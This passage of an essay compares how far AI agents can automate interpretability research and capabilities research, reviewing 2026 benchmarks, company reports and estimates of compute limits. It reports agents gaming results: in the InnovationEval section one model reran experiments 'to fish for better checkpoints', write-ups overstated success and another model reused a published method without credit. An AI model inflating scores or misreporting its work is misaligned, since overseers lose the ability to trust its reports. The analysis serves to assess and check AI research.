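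Circuits are harder to explain than single features because an agent has to work out what each part does and how the parts fit together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers, each of which carries out a short program, such as calculating what fraction of the letters so far are "x". A compiler turned the programs into networks, which were then retrained to make their weights look more natural. The circuits contain 163 components in total, and the program shows what each one should do. The agent therefore can't succeed by remembering a famous paper, a problem Haklay and colleagues had found with published circuits.

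The agent, HyVE, gets the circuit's location and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component one of five general roles, describes what the component does and says what the whole circuit computes.

| Model running HyVE | Right role | Description quality | Right overall task | Code ran without error |
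|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Description quality is the lower of two AI judges' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The role scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, and an agent that always guessed that role would be right 44% of the time.

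The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing the proposals. On a sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that ran, but its tests often covered only part of the claim. Many of the coding errors were mistakes about array shapes or the use of a software library, and newer models probably make fewer of them. Incomplete tests are more worrying, because the agent gets a result and may not notice what the test left out.

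Testing improved the final answers less than one might expect. Without it, Gemini's accuracy on the overall task fell from 83% to 69%, and GPT-5.4's only from 63% to 60%. Good guesses are often right, so an agent has little reason to check them. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without telling it what steps to follow. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and worked out the answer from the examples without loading the model in the other four. More than half of its answers therefore had no causal evidence behind them, which scoring the answers alone would not reveal.

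Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged its descriptions of ten components. With Claude, HyVE got eight right and two partly right. With GPT-5.4, it got six right, three partly right and one wrong. With Gemini, which had been best at describing the small models, it got one right and seven wrong. Some components in Llama carry information about the answer without affecting it, and Gemini often mistook them for causes of the answer. One circuit isn't much evidence, but the results give some reason to doubt that good performance on artificial models will carry over to ordinary ones.

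### Running a whole project

In all these tests, people had already decided what to look for. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a project from a broad topic to its conclusions. The system has four stages, each with its own agent. A hypothesis agent searches a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, and a larger one covering other sciences, then proposes something to test. An experiment agent chooses models, data and measurements, then runs the experiment. A verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments and that the finding holds when the method, data or model changes. If the finding doesn't hold, an iteration agent sends the project back for revision, with advice from a separate review by GPT-5.4.

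Wang and colleagues first had Mechanist reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 rated the results, and Mechanist ran the experiments more reliably than Claude Code or an earlier system called AI-Scientist. Reproduction is a good test of experimental skill, though the published paper already supplies the question and the method.

In one of its own projects, Mechanist studied how models confuse facts with people's beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model might wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Mechanist found both errors in several model families and looked for their cause in Pythia-1B, a small open model.

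It ranked the attention heads by their importance to each kind of question, then switched off the leading ones by setting their outputs to zero:

| Heads switched off | Reports what James believes | Reports the true fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The numbers are accuracies. Switching off the head in layer 4 hardly affected the model's prediction of ordinary text, so the damage was quite specific. Mechanist also used Pythia's saved checkpoints to track the heads through training, and found that the ability to report someone else's belief appeared before the ability to retain the fact.

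This is good work, and a human team could have published it. It is less certain that Mechanist has found what Wang and colleagues call a "mechanism theory of belief". The results in the table would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the layer 4 head promotes the place named in the prompt and the other three promote the place the model learned in training. With those three switched off, the model would answer "Los Angeles" to both questions, which would give high accuracy on James's belief and low accuracy on the fact. The ablations alone don't show that either group of heads has anything to do with belief as such.

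People still set the topic, resource limits and success criteria, gave the experiment agent a library of 32 existing methods, and could step in at any point to redirect the work. Other AI models did most of the checking, which is a reason for caution because many agent-written projects failed the reproducibility checks that Bai and colleagues ran.

### Do interpretability tools help the agents?

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent understands a model better when it can read the model's activations, and found no benefit. If readable internals are an advantage, this access should have helped.

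The researchers began by collecting odd behaviour from ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B answered that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. An investigating agent tried several changes to the prompt and found that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the mistakes to one in 30. A full investigation like this takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars, and the researchers have run thousands.

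Each experiment also provides a test question. A second agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Some agents see only this text. Others can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a system that describes activations in plain English, or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about them.

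None of the tools made the predictions more accurate for either of the two models under study, whether the predicting agent came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but it found nothing that helped.

The agents used the tools' output, which sometimes led them to the right answer but misled them about as often. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. The plain-English descriptions included an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the randomNum case, an agent might learn that the model was representing both parameter names and number ranges, which the agent could have guessed from the conversation.

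In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite this result as evidence that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gain, which they treat as an open problem. The result is solid, but it covers a narrower range of tools than their claim suggests. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, the best tools for finding causes, because an agent that can intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. The cause was also always somewhere in the prompt, where an agent without tools could read it.

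Tools do help when the cause isn't in the prompt. A goal that researchers have planted in a model tends to show up in its activations as a concept that nothing in the conversation explains, so an agent can easily spot it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a model's own neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Their method compares each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning and needs no sparse autoencoder.

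It's unclear which case is more like the ones that matter for safety. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may give no sign of this in its output, but the suspicion may not stand out in its activations as sharply as a planted goal. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which the plain-English tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely. Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone.

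If agents can do as well without looking inside the model, much of the research they automate will be the study of model behaviour. This research is useful and apparently takes few resources, but it doesn't depend on the readable internals that were supposed to distinguish interpretability from other research.

### Choosing questions and inventing methods

Sorting this work by stage shows how unevenly researchers have tested it:

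| Work | Choosing the question | Running experiments | Interpreting results | Inventing a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and labelling features | People | Agents | Agents, with some bad misreadings | Not tested |
| Explaining circuits | People | Agents, with many coding errors | Agents, often only partly right | Not tested |
| Whole projects | People choose the topic, agents the hypothesis | Agents | Agents | Agents combine existing methods |
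| Explaining odd behaviour | Agents, from prompts that people supply | Agents | Agents | Agents adjust existing tools |

Agents can evidently choose a sensible question within a topic. Mechanist's hypotheses scored higher for novelty, impact and testability than those of Claude Code and AI-Scientist. High ratings don't guarantee good results, but at least one of its proposals led to a surprising one. Earlier researchers had found that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated training data, such as lists of numbers. Mechanist tested whether a model can also pass on a behavior through examples of the opposite behavior. It trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the teacher's safe answers and trained a student model on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student trained by a normal teacher.

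That finding extends a known effect by one step. It's much less clear whether agents can choose a research direction, or recognise that a whole line of work is mistaken. In one current example, that judgement came from a person, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who spent months studying neurons and now thinks the field largely misread the evidence that led it to sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues as a working hypothesis that people can already understand most neurons directly. Once that is decided, agents can do much of the remaining work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write descriptions of neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predict when the neurons fire. If Cammarata is right, skill at searching a sparse autoencoder may soon matter less.

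None of these studies tested agents on inventing a new interpretability method. In the closest attempt, which failed, Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting existing tools. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested did invent new training methods, but they had benchmark scores to improve. Interpretability methods have no comparable score, so it's hard to tell how much of the weak performance comes from the agents and how much from the feedback they get.

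Agents still misread their own results, so people have to check their work, and the more agents produce, the more there is to check. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of machine-written explanations, perhaps 5%. For the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, that would be 1.5 million explanations. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate how often the explanations are wrong, but not to find a particular dangerous feature whose explanation is wrong.

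## How much capabilities research can AI agents do now?

Researchers have measured agents more thoroughly in capabilities research than in interpretability, partly because AI companies now publish figures about their own staff. The results seem to conflict. Agents can finish some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. But when Epoch AI gave two leading models thousands of hours of computing time to invent a training method, the models achieved very little.

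### Tasks with checkable answers

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

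Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

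The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. An error of that size would matter less for forecasts, because at the current pace horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

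METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a smaller study of people working with AI. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times faster. The study doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it is a pilot with one task, scored only by the script's running time.

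Models do worse when feedback is slow or unclear. METR had models design new AI evaluations, but the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

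Agents' weakness at designing useful evaluations affects capabilities research as well as interpretability. A team that changes a model's training needs tests to find out what improved, and when models become too capable for the old tests, someone has to design new ones.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it examined whether AI progress had accelerated. The three measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

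### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total hours had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents would cost more than $600 at customer prices. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

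OpenAI acknowledges that running agents for longer isn't the same as getting more research done. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code was the largest category in January and has grown since, and agents now do much more monitoring of training runs and technical troubleshooting. High-level planning is still a minimal part of their output. OpenAI's researchers post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

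Agents also need a lot of steering. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge which tasks succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates may not hold for vaguer requests.

According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, agents now complete 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI took this as a sign that AI development will speed up, in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding.

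Efficiency research includes speeding up inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The Alignment Forum forecast rated efficiency higher for feedback than interpretability or any other capabilities area. If agents still fail at most of the complex coding this work requires, a clear score is evidently not enough to make work easy to automate. Length may explain some of the difference, since checking a run is probably a shorter job than rewriting inference code.

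### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about tasks inside the two companies. It uses an 80% success rate and extrapolates METR's trend. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as OpenAI's (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as Google's (about nine minutes).

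The factor of 133 exaggerates the gap between METR's benchmark and the workplace, because METR's measured 27 hours is for 50% success. Under METR's formula, the 80% horizon is

h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

If β is 0.6, for example, 27 hours shrinks to 5.4 hours. That is still 27 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam is right that the gap is large.

Part of it probably comes from how people measure the time humans need for a task. An engineer who knows a company's code might need 12 minutes for a change that would take a newcomer hours, and the people who attempt benchmark tasks are usually new to them. Benchmark designers also need tasks that a computer can mark, which Naam thinks biases them towards clearly defined problems. Real requests are often vague, and some are impossible. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed at more than 80% of them.

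The gap is smaller at 50% success. Agents complete 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. At 80% success, the length falls to 12 minutes. Such a steep drop suggests that success on OpenAI's tasks depends on much besides their length.

Nobody has published workplace figures like these for interpretability. The interpretability results in the previous section come from benchmarks and demonstrations, and agents might do much worse on the tasks that interpretability researchers would give them.

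### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Success on single tasks doesn't show whether a company's research as a whole is faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to find out at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

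In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

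METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. The speed-up from AI would therefore be

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

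METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives speed-ups of about 1.2 to 2.1, if the 80% figure is right. These speed-ups don't include the help AI gave before October 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

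Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about the speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the company's public report in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up. In a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

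### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on the compute used in training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Multiplied together, these give "effective compute", so their growth rates add up. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and m the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. To double the total without faster growth in compute, research has to raise m to

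2(c + m) − c = 2m + c

which is 2 + c/m times its old value. If c is between half of m and all of it, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributes.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute fixed, improving algorithms two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

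The agreement between 10 and 12 isn't strong evidence. Cotra's figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally, and self-reports are unreliable. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

The amount of code engineers write gives another rough estimate. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, tried several standard economic models and found that an eightfold rise implies coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. This assumes that the new code is as good and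 as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up capabilities research at Anthropic, but poor evidence about how much. Even a 1.2x speed-up would matter for which field is automated first, because interpretability research would then need a speed-up greater than 1.2x to have a head start.

### Inventing a training method

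Epoch AI's InnovationEval, the test mentioned earlier in which agents inflated their scores, is probably the best evidence on whether agents can invent something. Owen and Bye gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, all without internet access.

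The researchers compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came out too recently for either model to have seen it. An agent's score was the fraction of SDPO's gain over the existing technique that the agent achieved.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared the two at similar training times and counted only the gain made within the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have got that by copying existing methods.

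Both write-ups barely mentioned earlier work and described the agents' mechanisms at length, even though those mechanisms had little effect. A reader who trusted the write-ups would have thought the project had succeeded.

Access to the published method, SDPO, helped the models less than one would expect. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reimplementing SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still didn't match the published result. They conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, in addition to coming up with them.

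This result is some evidence against the common view that AI is good at engineering and bad at insight, because turning a published method into a working one is mostly engineering, and the agents had plenty of compute. But a paper rarely includes every detail that makes a method work, and people who reimplement one often need several attempts to work out the missing details.

InnovationEval also sets a high standard. SDPO is a published success, and most ideas that researchers try fail, so a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good. The result covers only one innovation, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have done.

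### Why agents tune better than they invent

Anthropic has an internal test in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test involves the same sort of work as Karpathy's autoresearch.

When an agent is asked for a new method, its final result is also measured by a number, but that number is much less useful while the agent is working. Suppose an agent has 20 possible changes to a training recipe and each test takes 30 GPU-hours. With 3,000 GPU-hours it can run 100 tests, enough to try every change five times. If some of the changes help on their own, it will probably find them.

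Now suppose that the real improvement needs three particular changes together, and that any one of them alone makes the model slightly worse. There are

20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140

ways to choose three changes, and 100 tests cover fewer than a tenth of them. An agent that keeps only what helps will also discard each of the three when it tries them separately. To find the combination, it needs a reason to think that the three belong together, and enough confidence in that reason to continue after some bad results. Fable 5.1 had the right method in front of it and abandoned it after several negative experiments.

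Noise makes this worse. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports only the best run, the reported score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. An agent has more reason to do this when real gains are rare, because luck is then the easiest way to get a better score. Fable 5 described its own repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

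Tuning existing methods can still advance a field considerably. Most of the gain in the NanoGPT speedrun came from techniques that contributors took from existing papers and libraries. Even agents that can't invent anything could do much of that borrowing and adjusting. Anthropic's progress could therefore have doubled even though agents scored so badly on InnovationEval. People can supply the new ideas, while agents test them sooner, fix broken runs and improve the methods that work.

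That arrangement suits capabilities research well because much of its progress comes from small, measurable gains. Interpretability would benefit as much only if its progress also came mostly from applying existing methods. Some of its progress, such as labelling features, does come from applying them, but a change of direction like the one Cammarata proposes doesn't.

### Comparing the two fields

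Nobody seems to have tested the same agents on matched tasks from both fields, so any comparison has to rely on results that researchers collected for other purposes.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both interpretability and capabilities research. On SAEScientist-Bench, the interpretability test, it scored 57, about two thirds of the 86 scored by the experts' features. On InnovationEval, the capabilities test, it achieved 15% of the human gain. These scores don't show that Sol is better at interpretability, because SAEScientist-Bench is an easier test. The model only has to pick one feature from an existing list, which is more like tuning than inventing. In an interpretability test as hard as InnovationEval, it would have to find a better way of decomposing a model than the sparse autoencoder.

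Claude Fable 5's attempts at interpretability and capabilities research were more similar to each other. It failed to make existing interpretability tools more useful or to find a useful post-training technique. But it had one night to work on the tools and 3,000 GPU-hours to look for the technique, and no one knows whether a skilled person could have made the tools more useful.

Attempts to reproduce published work are only weak evidence that interpretability is easier to automate, because the interpretability and capabilities attempts were judged by different standards. Mechanist reproduced 16 interpretability papers, and reviewers were reasonably satisfied with how well it carried out the experiments. Fable 5 had the SDPO paper but failed to match SDPO's performance. It was judged on whether its model performed as well as the original researchers' model, and got no credit for running the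 experiments properly.

Agents' errors are easier to compare across the two fields than their scores. In both, agents run standard experiments competently but then draw conclusions that their own results don't support. For example, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature labeled "Portuguese" that responded more to English, and Sol reported a capabilities gain that came partly from repeated runs. A second team can expose a false capabilities gain by retraining and measuring the model, but a wrong feature description may go unnoticed until someone thinks of the right example to test it on.

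Evidence about the speed of a whole field exists only for capabilities research. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration because AECI gives a score for every model over several years. Interpretability has no similar index of how much people understand about models, so researchers might not be able to tell whether its pace had doubled or stayed the same.

The companies' published figures don't separate safety teams from capabilities teams, so they can't show whether AI helps safety teams less. OpenAI's September report counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build infrastructure. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns how capable the models are. Chan and colleagues noted the same gap in March 2026, and say safety might be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, for instance if models hide misbehaviour.

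They recommend that companies track the difference, and think the easiest ways to start are staff surveys and tests of agents on research tasks. Controlled trials would give better evidence but take more work. A trial could follow METR's pilot and have people do the same interpretability task with either an older or a newer model. The task would need a trustworthy score, such as finding a goal that someone has planted in a model. A rough comparison within one company might take much less effort. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work by phase of research, and could presumably sort it by team too.

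## Do compute limits and company spending favour one field?

The best argument that interpretability will get a head start is that it needs fewer chips. A team has to train models to test an idea for pre-training, and the largest runs take weeks on chips that other teams also want. An agent that writes the training code in a minute instead of a day barely shortens the project. An interpretability researcher can often work on a small or finished model, where an experiment takes seconds, so most of the project's time goes into choosing experiments, writing code and reading results. Agents can do much of this work. This is why the Alignment Forum forecast rated interpretability so far above pre-training on compute.

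Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the size of the effect. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 20 are for waiting on training runs. If agents do the other 80 days of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4 days and the whole project takes 24, which is about 4.2 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

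| Share that stays the same | Rest becomes 20 times faster | Rest becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |

If capabilities projects spent half their time waiting for training runs and interpretability projects spent a tenth, agents that did all the other work 20 times faster would make interpretability research 6.9 times faster overall and capabilities research only 1.9 times faster. Those shares are invented, but a gap like that would give interpretability a substantial advantage.

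Human review can also hold a project up. If people have to check an agent's explanation before anyone can rely on it, the time they spend checking stays the same too. An interpretability project that spends 10% of its time waiting for chips and 40% on human review would also speed up by only 1.9 times, and would lose its lead.

### How far can labour replace compute?

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but researchers can sometimes reduce it by working harder. They might find a smaller experiment that answers the same question, or think for longer and drop a bad idea before testing it. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard production function combines compute K and labour L into research effort:

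effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips limits research however many agents a company runs. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Cotra used this version, with equal weights, to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers.

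With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour would multiply research effort as follows:

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Epoch AI has argued that σ might be about 0.7, because economists found roughly that value for labour and capital in American manufacturing, though manufacturing is not much of a guide to AI research. If σ were 0.7, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought.

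Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

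They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's best model. This version counts how many experiments of that size a company can run, instead of measuring its raw compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

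The two estimates disagree because, relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. The companies shifted their spending towards compute throughout. If raw compute matters, they were replacing labour with something cheaper. If frontier-sized experiments matter, they were spending more and more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, presumably because researchers couldn't do without it.

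The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate isn't secure either. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

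The assumed ratio also seems inconsistent with a later estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis which estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

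Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the whole debate relies on weak data and assumptions. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams extra labour or compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

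The argument is mostly about whether AI could improve itself explosively, and the last column of the table matters most for that question. The middle column is more useful for judging which field AI will automate first, and its estimates are closer together. Ten times the labour makes research 2.4 to 4.6 times faster unless σ is much lower than 0.7. If extra labour added almost nothing, it would also be hard to explain how AI caused most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

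The weight on compute may matter more than σ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an estimate by Ho and Whitfill that, with σ at 1, compute has about two thirds of the weight at OpenAI. Ten times the labour would then speed up research by

10^0.33 ≈ 2.1

None of these estimates covers interpretability. If compute had only a tenth of the weight there, ten times the labour would speed up research by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 7.9. So interpretability could gain a large advantage even if σ were the same in both fields, provided it needs that little compute.

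### Capabilities research that needs few chips

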